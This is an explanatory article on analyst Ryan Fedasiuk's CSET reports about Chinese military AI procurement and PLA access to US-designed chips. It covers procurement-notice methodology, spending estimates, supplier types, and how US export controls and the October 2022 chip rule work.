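# Ryan Fedasiuk on Chinese military AI procurement and access to US chips

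## Who Ryan Fedasiuk is, and how Chinese military purchasing and US export controls work

Ryan Fedasiuk is an American analyst of China and technology. He is best known for two reports on the artificial intelligence bought by the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, which answer to the Chinese Communist Party. Both reports draw on the PLA's own published purchasing notices. Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy's *Harnessed Lightning* (2021) surveyed the PLA's AI purchases in general, and CSET's *Silicon Twist* (2022) examined whose computer chips that AI runs on. Since then he has increasingly argued about how Washington should restrict the chip trade.

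He wrote both reports at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group that Georgetown University set up in 2019. His co-authors on the first were a software engineer and the head of CSET's translation team, which suggests that the work involved both programming and translation. He had previously worked at three other Washington policy organizations, mostly on aerospace and nuclear questions, according to CSET's alumni page, *Ryan Fedasiuk*. He holds a master's degree in security studies from Georgetown, where he also studied Mandarin.

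From 2022 to 2024 Fedasiuk advised the State Department on US-China bilateral affairs. According to the biography on the Federalist Society's website, he helped launch the department's Office of China Coordination and served as the US government's main point of contact with the Chinese embassy. The society, a conservative legal organization, notes that speakers usually supply these biographies themselves. In the same period he was an adjunct fellow at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, according to the CNAS page *Ryan Fedasiuk*. He is now a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a center-right think tank, and teaches open-source intelligence, which is intelligence drawn from public material, at Georgetown. His current view, given in *AI Exports and the Dream of a "Tech West"* (Fedasiuk, 2026), is that America should export advanced computing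 power, but not to China.

### What the PLA wants AI for

Chinese defense writers divide the PLA's modernization into three phases. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) defines mechanization as bringing in advanced machinery, informatization as the use of networks and data, and intelligentization as the use of emerging technologies like AI. For a coastal missile battery, mechanization means putting the launchers on trucks, informatization means connecting the trucks to a distant radar and a headquarters, and intelligentization means adding software that identifies a warship in the radar picture and recommends when to fire.

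Fedasiuk and colleagues report that the PLA made mechanization a priority in the 1980s and declared it "basically achieved" in 2020. Informatization has been the main push since the 1990s, and the PLA wants to complete it by its centenary in 2027. Fedasiuk and colleagues trace intelligentization to China's 2015 defense white paper. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* recounts that Chinese leader Xi Jinping urged the PLA to speed it up in a 2017 Party Congress speech. The phases overlap a good deal. Fedasiuk and colleagues quote the analyst Dean Cheng, who observed that some units already flew drones and passed targeting data over networks while others were still replacing towed artillery with self-propelled guns.

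It is less clear whether intelligentization is a firm program. The PLA had yet to adopt a definition of the word, let alone a formal plan, according to *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead*, from CSBA, a Washington defense think tank. One of the Chinese theorists it cites expected Star Wars to become a reality. Such theorists' writing conveys little more than ambition, which is one reason to look at what the PLA pays for.

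The PLA also increasingly turns to commercial companies for AI because its traditional suppliers, China's state-owned defense conglomerates, have historically struggled to develop the technology, Probasco and colleagues write. This shift is guided by military-civil fusion, a policy that draws civilian firms, universities and technology into military development.

McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, trace military-civil fusion to 1978, when Deng Xiaoping, concerned mainly with the civilian economy, encouraged military-linked state firms to make civilian goods as well. Hu Jintao introduced it under its present name in 2007, and Xi then "expanded, intensified, and accelerated" it, in ChinaFile's words (2021). Xi's version is meant to give the PLA access to civilian technology and to make the old conglomerates compete with outsiders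 for contracts. Beijing now uses the phrase less in public, though McFaul and colleagues think the goals have stayed the same.

Much of the policy works through fairly ordinary instruments such as state investment funds, technology brokers and an AI industry alliance, and it does not turn every Chinese technology company into an arm of the military. Fedasiuk and colleagues found some suppliers that advertise themselves as "military-civil fusion enterprises" and others that were private companies glad to have the PLA as a customer. McFaul and colleagues, who looked at later contracts, could not tell whether the policy had produced such suppliers.

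### How the PLA buys, and what it publishes

In January 2015 the PLA opened a website for weapons procurement. The site would publish the military's equipment needs, policies and purchasing notices, and the government hoped it would help private companies enter the defense market, IBTimes UK reported in *China launches military procurement website to make defence operations more transparent*. The site's first open competition ended that April. More than 20 suppliers bid, and five, some military and some civilian, won orders for goods worth about 90 million yuan ($14.5 million), according to China Daily (2015). The goods were basic equipment: supply containers, protective masks, weapon kits and lighting.

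Later reforms included pricing rules for civilian contractors and published catalogs of the equipment the military wants developed, according to War on the Rocks. New basic regulations on equipment procurement took effect in November 2021, but Cranny-Evans, Cociani and Dominguez noted in *China introduces new military equipment procurement regulations* that very few details were released. SecurityWeek mentions a further set in 2024 on competitive bidding. Over the decade, the reforms have moved toward wider competition, which requires some publicity so that companies know which contracts they can bid on.

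A single purchase can produce several notices. Suppose a naval institute wants software that finds submarines in sonar data. It may first publish a requirement, which describes the need, or send an inquiry to possible suppliers. It then invites companies to compete by publishing a request for bids. A contract award names the winner, and a later notice may modify or annul the contract. Sometimes the institute picks one supplier without considering others, which is called sole-source procurement. A little under one in five awards in the notices from 2020 behind Fedasiuk's reports were sole-source.

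Requirement notices and requests for bids show what a unit lacks, or thinks it lacks. It may want something far beyond what anyone can supply, such as software that nobody knows how to write. Award notices come closer to showing capability, because a supplier has agreed to provide the item.

The PLA also sorts its notices by secrecy, into public, confidential and secret. About three-quarters of the 2020 notices were public, a fifth were confidential, and some 3 percent were secret. Every notice had a title, but the public ones also gave the requesting unit, the intended user, the budget and the winner, though not always all of these. By Fedasiuk and colleagues' counts, the PLA restricted just over half of its requirement notices but only about one in eight of its award notices. An analyst working from public notices therefore sees a good deal more of what the PLA bought through this system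 than of what it said it needed.

Some buyers are military units, such as the Navy or the Rocket Force. Many others are state-owned defense companies, like the aircraft maker AVIC or the rocket and satellite maker CASC, and their hundreds of subsidiaries. The companies awarded most of the 18,354 public equipment contracts in the 2020 collection. The PLA's service branches awarded only 3,726, and regional commands and military research institutes awarded the rest. Fedasiuk and colleagues call all of these "PLA contracts" because they appear in the PLA's official procurement records. The label is broad. A naval unit that orders an underwater drone presumably means to use it, but a sensor ordered by CASC, which also sells to the PLA, might go into a weapon, a civilian satellite or a test bench.

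Fedasiuk and colleagues argue that purchasing records are better evidence than speeches and doctrine because a military with limited money reveals what it finds useful by what it buys, while an officer can write an essay about robot warfare at no cost. Probasco and colleagues found the PLA's requests for bids strikingly explicit, even on sensitive subjects, which answers the worry that a secretive military would publish nothing of interest. They suggest that the PLA was trying to reach commercial vendors outside the usual defense industry, who need to know what to build.

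The notices still have serious limits as evidence. An award records an order but doesn't show whether the goods arrived, worked, or reached a unit in the field, and Fedasiuk and colleagues write only that the PLA "ostensibly received" them. The notices contain very little about technical specifications, so "intelligent" in a contract title may mean machine learning or simpler automation. The biggest programs are probably classified. Probasco and colleagues found no major weapons systems among more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024. The 2020 notices also come from an unusual year because the pandemic disrupted supply chains, a caution that CSET attached to a 2023 comparison of US and Chinese military purchases.

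This kind of research has also become harder to check. According to CSET's page for *Harnessed Lightning*, the center posted the report's raw award data online. Five years later, Probasco and colleagues left out citations to individual requests, partly because the requests are sensitive and partly because the documents are no longer accessible online.

### How US export controls work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces export controls on technology with both civilian and military uses. Sellers need a license to export a controlled item, and BIS can refuse to grant one. The United States has prohibited arms sales to China since 1989. By 2021, Fedasiuk and colleagues write, it also applied a presumption of denial when known Chinese military buyers sought items relevant to national security. Under this presumption, an application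 fails unless there is a strong reason to approve it.

People often confuse three US government lists of Chinese organizations. BIS's Entity List restricts what American firms may sell or supply to the organizations on it. The Treasury Department's list of "Chinese Military-Industrial Complex Companies" restricts Americans from investing in those companies' securities. The Defense Department publishes a list of Chinese military companies under Section 1260H of the 2021 defense authorization act, mainly to inform Americans about who they may be dealing with. Only the Entity List is an export control, so a company on the Treasury's list can still be free to buy American chips even if it finds it hard to raise American money.

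A hypothetical case helps distinguish the kinds of control. A naval research laboratory in Wuhan is on the Entity List and wants fifty high-end graphics processors from an American company to train a model that recognizes ships. A Shenzhen trading company that has a dozen employees and is not on any list offers to get them.

An end-user control depends on who the buyer is. If the laboratory orders the processors itself, the American seller needs a license and will almost certainly not get one. The trading company's order looks like any other commercial order, so the seller ships them. Passing the processors on to the laboratory breaks US rules, which also cover resale inside China, but BIS can act only if it finds out. It can then add the trading company to the Entity List, though the owner can register a new company the following week.

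Something similar happens with other goods. Fedasiuk and colleagues describe a Beijing firm, Zhongtian Yonghua, that was not on any US list when it won a 2020 contract to supply intelligent sensor equipment to CASC. A business directory described it mainly as a distributor of imported instruments, including several American brands. The case shows how ordinary an intermediary supplier can look, but it does not prove that American instruments went to CASC under this contract or that anyone broke a law.

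According to CSET's summary of *Silicon Twist*, a crackdown on such intermediaries would struggle because chips are hard to track and there are a great many potential vendors. The PLA can also benefit from US-designed chips without dealing with a reseller. It often buys finished AI systems from Chinese universities and private companies, which buy the chips themselves. Our laboratory, for example, could order a trained ship-recognition system from a local university without ordering any chips.

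A capability-based control depends on what the item can do. BIS sets a technical line, such as a certain computing speed, and exporting any chip above it to China requires a license, whoever the buyer is. The American seller therefore can't fill the trading company's order without a license, even if BIS doesn't know the laboratory exists. The US took this approach in its October 2022 chip rule. The drawback is that the control also applies to a hospital in Chengdu that wants the same processors to read scans, while the laboratory can still buy chips just below the line. Companies in Taiwan and South Korea make many of these chips, and CSET warns in its summary that controls of this type need the support of US allies and partners to be effective.

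When the rules require a license application, a countrywide presumption of denial means that officials refuse both the trading company and the hospital unless the applicant can show a strong reason for approval. Officials do not have to prove that the trading company is a front. Without the presumption, they would weigh each case on its merits and would again have to work out who the buyer really is. The think tank IAPS has this concern about the decision to license sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China under a volume cap. Its *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* concludes that nobody can feasibly control who ends up using the chips.

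A presumption of denial allows exceptions, unlike a full embargo. CSET rejected an embargo on chips for China in its summary, saying it would alienate partners in the region and endanger the US semiconductor industry in the long run. At the time, Fedasiuk himself preferred controls based on technical characteristics. He told FedScoop, a government technology news outlet, that they would give the Commerce Department, and BIS in particular, "much more latitude to act at its own initiative" against problematic transfers.

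## What the Chinese military bought in 2020: the report "Harnessed Lightning"

*Harnessed Lightning*, which Fedasiuk and colleagues published in October 2021, uses 343 AI-related contracts from eight months of 2020 to infer the PLA's priorities, its spending and the makeup of its supplier base. Most analysis of Chinese military AI before 2021 dealt with what the PLA hoped to have rather than what it had ordered. Fedasiuk also presented the findings in an opinion piece for Politico Magazine.

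### How 66,207 records became 343 contracts

The collection holds 66,207 notices that appeared between March 30 and December 1, 2020. Fedasiuk and colleagues kept the 21,086 that announced an award and dropped the classified ones. That left 18,354 public awards for everything from toilet seats and ball bearings to combat drones. They searched the names of these contracts for 14 terms, including "algorithm," "intelligent," "unmanned," "prediction" and "robot," and got 523 matches.

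Many of the matches had nothing to do with AI. The Chinese word for "learning" appears in "machine learning" but also in the names of military education contracts, and "automatic" matched a lot of factory machinery. After a manual review of the 523 matches, "Harnessed Lightning" excluded 180, including "intelligent welding systems" and molds for making drones. It kept off-the-shelf drones, intelligent weather monitoring and intelligent power distribution. The remaining 343 were 1.9 percent of the public awards.

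The label "AI-related" is therefore broad, and includes even drones that a soldier may steer by hand. The search also missed some contracts. For example, it would not have found one for a "speech recognition system" if the title had none of the 14 terms. The authors broadened the terms over several rounds to reduce such misses, but did not estimate how many remained.

They then used the contracts' names and descriptions to sort the 343 contracts into seven uses, plus "other." They call this step subjective and checked it with Elicit, a research assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-3 language model. Elicit used the authors' labels for some contracts as examples to label others, and its labels matched theirs half the time. One author reviewed the disagreements, changed some labels and ran Elicit again, and agreement rose to 62 percent. Where the labels still differed, the authors kept their own.

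This is a fairly weak check. Elicit learned the categories from the same people whose work it was checking, and relabeling contracts after seeing its answers would tend to raise agreement anyway. A program that answered "vehicles" every time would have matched about 35 percent of the final labels. Mislabeling doesn't affect the total of 343, but in the smaller categories, moving five contracts can change a count by a third.

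### What the contracts were for

| Use | Contracts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligent and autonomous vehicles | 121 | An autonomous tanker truck for the Ground Force |
| Intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance | 63 | A "multilingual intelligent text processing system" for the Strategic Support Force |
| Predictive maintenance and logistics | 38 | An intelligent packaging system for bullets, $275,000 |
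| Information and electronic warfare | 29 | An "internet public opinion AI clustering system" for a military university |
| Simulation and training | 22 | A drone simulation and training center, $630,000 |
| Command and control | 15 | Decision-making software for battalion and company commanders |
| Automated target recognition | 14 | Target recognition software for unmanned surface vessels |

The other 41 contracts fit none of these uses. The Strategic Support Force handled space, cyber and electronic warfare at the time and has since been split into three forces. It awarded 65 of the 343 contracts, more than any other service branch. The Ground Force awarded 58, the Navy 51, the Air Force 10 and the Rocket Force 4. AI made up about 5 percent of the branches' public contracts, compared with 1.9 percent for all buyers.

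Many of the purchases are more ordinary than their categories suggest. In June and July 2020, the Navy's Submarine Academy bought ship-tracking data from Elane, a Chinese company that runs a public shipping website. Most ships broadcast this data for safety. The academy wanted it processed in bulk, presumably to learn which ships normally sail where.

Other titles are hard to interpret. In October 2020 the Ground Force placed a $900,000 order for "drone swarm targets." Fedasiuk and colleagues treat it as a step in the PLA's work on swarms but say it is unclear from the contract what an engagement would look like. The order could also be for cheap drones for air-defense crews to practice on.

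The small number of command and control contracts is probably misleading, since Fedasiuk and his coauthors expect the most significant projects to be classified. They therefore also used company advertising. One firm, StarSee, showed software that appeared to track Chinese aircraft flying near an American destroyer off California. They could not confirm from the records that the PLA had bought every system they describe from advertising, so these examples show what companies were offering.

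### Submarines, jamming and autonomous weapons

"Harnessed Lightning" draws two main conclusions about the PLA's war plans: that the PLA wants AI to weaken the American advantage in undersea warfare, and that it wants AI to jam the sensors and communications that American forces depend on.

The PLA Navy has long been poor at finding submarines, and a network of underwater drones and seabed sensors might help. The 2020 contracts include only five for autonomous underwater vehicles, along with others for seabed mapping and software to recognize targets at sea. Fedasiuk and colleagues also cite the performance of Chinese research vehicles. In 2020 one dived below 10,000 meters in the Mariana Trench, and another spent 37 days crossing 1,250 miles of the South China Sea. They expect the Navy to keep expanding its fleet of underwater vehicles for five to ten years, but say that short battery life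 and unreliable computer vision make it unclear whether the fleet will change the military balance under water.

The contracts give weaker support for the conclusion about jamming. "Harnessed Lightning" lists seven electronic warfare contracts as examples, and only one has a title that mentions jamming. That contract is for research on a drone that carries microwave reconnaissance and jamming equipment. Another is for devices that switch fiber-optic lines automatically, which sounds more like protecting the PLA's own network. A third is for the "autonomous and controllable" conversion of a software management system. In Chinese technology policy that phrase usually means free of foreign control, so the contract may have nothing to do with AI. Chinese military writing provides stronger evidence, including a textbook from the National University of Defense Technology that recommends breaking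 the American battlefield network. The report also concludes that a "plurality" of the contracts concern information operations and control of the electromagnetic spectrum, but by its own count only 29 of 343 do, far fewer than concern vehicles.

"Harnessed Lightning" is more cautious about lethal autonomous weapons, which pick and attack targets without a human decision. It concludes only that the PLA "may yet develop" weapons that find and attack people on their own. Such weapons need target recognition, but so does a drone that marks a truck on an operator's screen. Chinese papers from the period reported accuracy above 80 percent, though many of the algorithms had been trained on stationary targets in overhead images. PLA officers also disagree about these weapons. Three PLA researchers wrote in 2021 that fully autonomous weapons lack moral responsibility and challenge humanitarian law,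 while others argue that humans will soon be too slow to respond to an attack.

### How much the PLA spends on AI

The report's best-known number is its estimate that the PLA likely spends more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. The estimate starts from China's official 2021 defense budget of $209 billion. In 2017, the last year with a breakdown, equipment accounted for a little over 41 percent of the budget, and the same share in 2021 would be about $86 billion. Multiplying that by 1.9 percent gives $1.6 billion.

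The 1.9 percent figure is a share of the number of contracts, so it can't be applied directly to the $86 billion. A $1,300 alarm system, the cheapest AI contract in the collection, counts as much as the most expensive one, a $3 million platform for managing drone data. If AI contracts tend to be smaller than other equipment contracts, AI's share of spending is below 1.9 percent.

The listed prices add up to far less than the $1.6 billion estimate. Of the 343 contracts, 205 listed a value, averaging about $240,000 each and totaling $49 million. (An endnote gives the total as 3.5 billion yuan, which must be a mistake for about 350 million.) If the other 138 contracts cost the same on average, the full set would come to $82 million over eight months, or roughly $120 million a year, less than a tenth of the estimate.

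Fedasiuk and colleagues call $1.6 billion a floor because the most expensive AI projects are probably secret and a lot of AI money goes into research and development that would not show up as purchases. But the endnote explaining the calculation gives that minimum on the condition that at least 1.9 percent of the PLA's equipment spending went to AI, and nothing in the public records establishes this. Warships, missiles and fighter jets take up much of any large military's equipment budget, so AI could easily be a smaller share of that budget than of small public orders. The estimate also depends heavily on which buyers are used to calculate the percentage. Using the service branches' 5 percent instead of 1.9 percent gives $4.3 billion.

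The lower figure, $1.6 billion, is a rough guess that could be too high or too low. The only minimum the records support is the $49 million in listed prices. "Harnessed Lightning" takes its upper figure from earlier CSET work, which put Chinese defense-related AI research at no more than about $2.7 billion in 2018. That estimate covers research, while the $1.6 billion covers equipment, so the two figures are not the lower and upper bounds of a single quantity.

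"Harnessed Lightning" also describes Chinese spending as "on par" with that of the US military. It cites earlier budget studies that put US spending in 2020 at $800 million to $1.3 billion for AI and a further $1.7 billion to $3.5 billion for unmanned and autonomous systems. Since the Chinese estimate of $1.6 billion to $2.7 billion includes drones and other vehicles, it should be compared with the American total of $2.5 billion to $4.8 billion, and it falls mostly below that range. Excluding vehicles leaves 222 Chinese contracts, or 1.2 percent, which by the same method means about $1 billion. That is within the American range for AI alone. "On par" is therefore defensible if unmanned systems are excluded, but it overstates Chinese spending if they are included. Both comparisons have the same weakness as the $1.6 billion estimate.

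The Record's *China's PLA has made 'extraordinary progress' in procuring AI for combat* still repeated that the two militaries appeared to spend about the same. A South China Morning Post story suggested that China could be investing more, according to CSET's notice of the article. China's spending is higher only if its total includes drones and the American figure excludes them.

### Who the suppliers were

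The supplier findings are more reliable because they rely on names rather than prices. Of the 343 contracts, 331 named a supplier, and Fedasiuk and colleagues identified 273 different ones. No supplier won more than four contracts. Private companies made up 166 of the 273, or 61 percent, and most of them had fewer than 50 employees. About a quarter of the suppliers were subsidiaries of state-owned enterprises, and most of the rest were universities and institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

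"Harnessed Lightning" overstates this result in two places. It says that private companies won 61 percent of the contracts, but 61 percent is their share of suppliers. Its summary also describes most suppliers as private technology companies founded after 2010, but the report counts 108 private companies founded since 2010, which is 40 percent of the 273 suppliers.

Only 22 of the suppliers, or 8 percent, were on any of the three US government lists of Chinese organizations. This is probably the report's most important finding for end-user controls. Some suppliers also had American investors. The venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, for example, had invested in EverSec, a cybersecurity company that won a contract for an early-warning platform for cyber threats. Some intermediary suppliers also sold foreign chips to the PLA.

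### What later contracts and requests add

CSET has since done two larger studies with different authors. For the first, McFaul and colleagues collected 2,857 AI-related award notices from 2023 and 2024. They used a much longer list of keywords and had OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini classify each notice separately. When the two methods gave different results, a person decided. This is a better check than the one in 2021, because the model was not trained on the researchers' answers.

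McFaul and colleagues found 1,560 contract winners and looked closely at the 338 that had won at least two contracts. Of these, 243 (72 percent) were "nontraditional vendors," meaning companies that do not report state ownership. In the 2020 data, 61 percent of suppliers were private, but the difference doesn't show that the private share grew. McFaul's team credited subsidiaries' contracts to their parent companies, so dozens of state-owned subsidiaries could count as one supplier. They also left out suppliers with only one win, which would have excluded most of those in the 2020 data.

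The newer study also reports contract values. Small private companies have clearly entered the market, but the old conglomerates still get the largest orders. Nontraditional vendors won 764 contracts, the most of any group, though the listed values totaled only $100.8 million. State-owned enterprises won $242.9 million, and their average contract was worth about $747,000, more than four times the vendors' $170,000. Eleven of the top 15 winners were state-owned enterprises or research institutions with defense ties.

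A few private companies have sold the Chinese military much more than small software orders. Sichuan Tengden, founded in 2016 by a former engineer at a state aircraft institute, sold its TB-001 combat drone to the Rocket Force, which has flown it on reconnaissance around Japan and Taiwan. McFaul and colleagues call it one of the first known cases of a private company supplying the PLA with a complete military system.

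The 2020 collection has 343 AI contracts over eight months, while the newer one has 1,039 for May to December 2023 and 1,249 for the same months of 2024. The counts for 2023 and 2024 are comparable and show a rise of about 20 percent. The apparent tripling since 2020 is not a reliable measure of growth, because the newer definition includes data collection and some computer hardware. The newer prices give another reason to doubt the $1.6 billion figure. The 2,090 notices with values total $535.5 million over two years despite the wider definition, though some notices from early 2023 are missing.

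The second study, by Probasco and colleagues, examined requests instead of awards over the same two years. They did not count requests by use because many lacked detail or combined several tasks. This avoids the labeling problem of 2021, but it also means nobody can say whether command software, for instance, has grown as a share of demand since 2020.

The requests support both of Fedasiuk's main inferences. Many were for detecting things under water, including software to recognize submarines by sound and to help torpedoes home in on targets. Others were for tools to interfere with satellite communications and for a library of jamming algorithms. Command and control, which was scarce in the 2020 awards, was prominent in the requests. One was for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once at distances of over 200 miles. Some requests, such as one for a system to make fake videos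 from a library of faces and voices, had no real counterpart in the 2020 contracts.

This is useful confirmation, though not fully independent, since it comes from the same research center and draws on the same kind of document. Much of it also depends on interpretation. Probasco and colleagues note that "algorithm" in a request about satellites may refer to ordinary orbital mechanics, and say they included such cases when in doubt.

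### Whether the PLA can use what it buys

*Harnessed Lightning* credits the PLA with "extraordinary progress in procuring AI systems." Many Chinese specialists think less of its ability to use them. For *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), CSET's Sam Bresnick read 130 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 and focused on 59 that discussed obstacles. PLA officers and researchers wrote 20 of these, and people in the defense industry wrote another 16.

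Their complaints were mostly about what surrounds an AI system. They worried that the PLA was bad at collecting and managing military data, lacked high-end sensors, and had weak standards and testing. They also doubted that its communications would keep working in a major war, and some feared that unreliable AI could hit friendly troops or cause unintended escalation.

Military AI software is easier to buy than to use, partly because the data it needs is hard to get. A navy can order recognition software for a few hundred thousand dollars, but to work at sea, the software needs many recordings of foreign ships from different angles and in different weather, which no Chinese supplier can sell off the shelf. Fedasiuk and colleagues write that the PLA has struggled to get the radar signatures it needs for target recognition, partly because it has so little combat experience. Lee writes in *Overtaking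 on the Curve?* that most Chinese analysts, and many foreign ones, seem to think the PLA is far from any revolutionary use of AI and is still working on institutional reform and basic capabilities.

This view relies on journal authors who may not know about secret projects and may soften their criticism to stay out of trouble. Their articles also predate DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company founded in 2023 whose models some PLA units have since requested. At a parade in September 2025, the PLA showed underwater drones and autonomous combat aircraft designed to fly beside piloted jets, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. The parade proved that the hardware exists but revealed little about how well the software works.

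The requests from 2023 and 2024 are consistent with a military that is still finding out what works. Many had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, and Probasco and colleagues think the PLA may not expect much from any single project. They could not tell which requests had led to a working system.

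## US-designed chips in Chinese military purchases: the report "Silicon Twist" and later evidence

In *Harnessed Lightning*, Fedasiuk and his coauthors found suppliers that mainly bought parts and data abroad and resold them to the PLA or to defense firms under US sanctions. Some of these suppliers showed processors from Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, in photos of their products. One that won a chip contract from the Strategic Support Force had registered a web domain with Nvidia's name in it. In June 2022, Fedasiuk, Karson Elmgren and Ellen Lu followed up with *Silicon Twist*, which used the same 2020 records to study the chips themselves.

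### 24 contracts and 97 chips

The study covers three kinds of AI chip. Graphics processors (GPUs) do many simple calculations at once, which makes them well suited to training machine-learning systems. Field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs) have circuits that the buyer can reconfigure after manufacture, and application-specific chips have circuits fixed for one kind of task.

According to Zafar's *AMD, NVIDIA & Intel's Advanced Chips Easily Available To Chinese Army*, a keyword search of about 21,000 award notices produced 323 contracts, 24 of which explicitly mentioned one of these chips. Only 11 of the 24 named specific products, mostly with quantities, so the 97 individual chips CSET identified are probably an undercount even for these 24 contracts. The American companies Nvidia, Xilinx (now part of AMD), Intel and Microsemi designed nearly all of the 97. Defense One's *US Chips Are Paving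 China's Path to AI Superiority* mistakenly gives the figure as 97 purchase records.

The known orders are modest. In April 2020 the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences chose a Tianjin company, Sitonholy, to supply Nvidia Titan V graphics cards. That August a subsidiary of CASC ordered Nvidia TX1 and Xilinx Virtex-7 processors from Beijing Hengsheng Technology. The Epoch Times, a newspaper fiercely opposed to the Chinese Communist Party, reported these details in *How the Chinese Military Is Buying American AI Chips* (2022). Another contract was for four Intel processors.

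Some of the chips that CSET calls "high-end" don't meet the standard in its own brief, which says that only chips made at the 12-nanometer node or below are suitable for cutting-edge neural networks. (A smaller node generally means more computing power for the same size and electricity.) The Titan V, a desktop card from 2017, just meets this standard. The TX1, a 20-nanometer processor for robots and drones, and the Virtex-7, an older 28-nanometer FPGA, do not. Such parts may work well in a weapon, but they wouldn't be used to train a leading AI model.

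"Silicon Twist" also found no orders for high-end AI chips from Chinese designers such as Huawei's HiSilicon, Sugon and Phytium. The PLA may still have bought some, because the search could only find chips named in a contract and could have missed an order for a complete server with Chinese processors inside. The PLA also awarded close to 2,000 classified contracts in the same months, and a military worried about foreign components might well buy its most sensitive equipment through such contracts.

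In its one-page summary, CSET says the cases "prove" that the Chinese military gains access to US-designed chips through intermediary suppliers. According to Zafar, however, CSET concedes in the full brief that there is no way to tell whether the chips reached the PLA, though it considers the suppliers fully capable of delivering them.

### Why end-user controls seemed likely to fail

*Silicon Twist* begins its policy argument with the suppliers. Every contract went to a Chinese intermediary rather than the American chip designer. The authors identified seven such intermediaries, none of which was on the Entity List or the Commerce Department's separate list of military end users. Sitonholy described itself as an authorized Nvidia distributor. The authors suspected that Beijing Hengsheng was a front company because its two contact email addresses also belonged to dozens of other Beijing consulting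 firms. The shared addresses suggest a front company, but they would also appear if an agent filed paperwork for many small companies.

CSET concluded that, under the law in early 2022, probably none of the 97 chips needed an export license from the United States or any other government. Most of the purchases were of GPUs, which were not controlled. The US rule on military end users did not apply to chips made and shipped abroad, even if an American company had designed them, and most of these chips came from factories in Taiwan and South Korea. A graphics card could therefore go from a Taiwanese factory to a Tianjin distributor and on to a PLA institute without a license.

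Washington could have extended the law to foreign-made chips and listed all seven suppliers, but "Silicon Twist" compared this to "whack-a-mole" because other vendors could replace those suppliers. According to the brief, as quoted by Defense One, chips in transit also "do not carry an easily observable signature."

Their last premise, that the PLA often buys finished AI systems instead of chips, is the hardest to answer. Even a perfect ban on chip sales to the PLA would leave the developers of those systems free to buy American chips. CSET expected a policy aimed narrowly at the PLA and the big state defense companies to have little effect on the quality of what the PLA gets. The earlier finding that most AI suppliers were private companies and few were on US lists makes the premise plausible, though the 24 chip contracts do not show how much military AI the PLA buys as finished systems.

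In 2022 Sitonholy won another military contract, worth about $117,000, to supply data-processing accelerators to a cyber unit in Guangdong, according to The Wire China. BIS did not put it on the Entity List until April 2024, four years after the Titan V award, which shows how slowly end-user controls can work. Bloomberg (2024) named three other Chinese companies listed with it. A Commerce Department official told senators that all four were "involved with providing AI chips to China's military modernization programs," The Japan Times (2024) reported. The official's statement is stronger evidence of supply than an award notice, but BIS can list a company with only "reasonable cause to believe" that the company is involved in such activity or poses a significant risk of it. Nvidia told The Wire China that it had not done business with Sitonholy for several years.

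### The proposed alternative and the rule of October 2022

"Silicon Twist" was just as doubtful about banning all AI chip sales to China. China bought about a quarter of the world's AI chips, worth an estimated $2.5 billion to $5 billion in 2021, so an embargo would cost American designers billions of dollars a year. It would also require Taiwan and South Korea to agree, and the report said their leaders would be extremely hard to persuade.

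"Silicon Twist" proposed a capability-based control that several governments would run together. The Commerce Department would identify the types of chip that matter most for training AI, and the countries that make them would screen the intended buyers before export. The proposal therefore combined capability-based and buyer-based controls, because a chip's technical features would determine which sales were reviewed and the buyer's identity could still determine the outcome. Fedasiuk was optimistic that partners would join, and told FedScoop that officials in Taiwan "would probably jump at" the idea.

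On October 7, 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2022) introduced a much stricter control based on chips' capabilities. It required a license to export chips above a certain performance level, or computers containing them, to China, or to transfer them within the country. BIS would review most applications under a presumption of denial. New provisions on foreign-made products extended US jurisdiction to some chips made abroad, which closed much of the gap that CSET had described. BIS acted without waiting for allies, but said it would switch to a multilateral control if other governments adopted one.

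For chips above the line, the rule came close to the embargo that Fedasiuk and his coauthors had rejected, but it did not cover many other chips. The restricted chips included Nvidia's A100, a powerful data-center chip introduced in 2020, but not the Titan V or the TX1, which fall well below the line. The rule therefore targeted more powerful chips than those in the best-documented purchases of 2020.

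The rule came four months after the brief, but the brief did not necessarily lead to it. BIS justified the rule mainly by citing China's use of advanced computing for military decision-making, nuclear and hypersonic weapons design, and surveillance. It had already sent Nvidia and AMD notices restricting some chip exports in late August, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. BIS shared part of CSET's diagnosis. In a passage on Americans who help Chinese chipmakers, it wrote that military-civil fusion made it harder to tell which items were for restricted uses.

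### What the PLA has sought since

The largest public study of later purchases is *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026), published by WireScreen, a company that sells data on Chinese businesses. In it, John Costello, a former US cyber official, examines more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records from 2019 through 2025 and traces a network of 374 companies behind them. More than 540 records listed specific chip models, most often the A100, which appeared in 177. The newer H100 appeared in 58. Another 87 listed the A800 or H800, versions that Nvidia had adapted to comply with the 2022 rule and that BIS restricted a year later.

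Some of the records predate the controls and many are requests, so these counts do not measure illegal purchases. The military and its suppliers had agreed on delivery in some cases, but the records do not document the delivery itself, according to The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* (2026). The records establish that military buyers kept asking for restricted chips and that companies kept offering to supply them. Costello went further than the records do when he told the newspaper that the data showed "directly and irrefutably" that US technology was equipping the Chinese military.

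The records also suggest that the controls had some effect. The Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, a military research institute on the Entity List, had more trouble getting chips after 2022. Some of its requests failed, and it had to republish them in another form. Costello told the Times that the controls slowed the military but that it adapted within about a year.

A few records specify the intended use. In January 2024, a Beijing-based military cyber unit sought four servers with A100 chips and required them to run the password-cracking program hashcat. The largest contract in the study, worth about $55 million, was for a 474-node computing cluster for the National University of Defense Technology, though WireScreen's announcement does not name a chip model.

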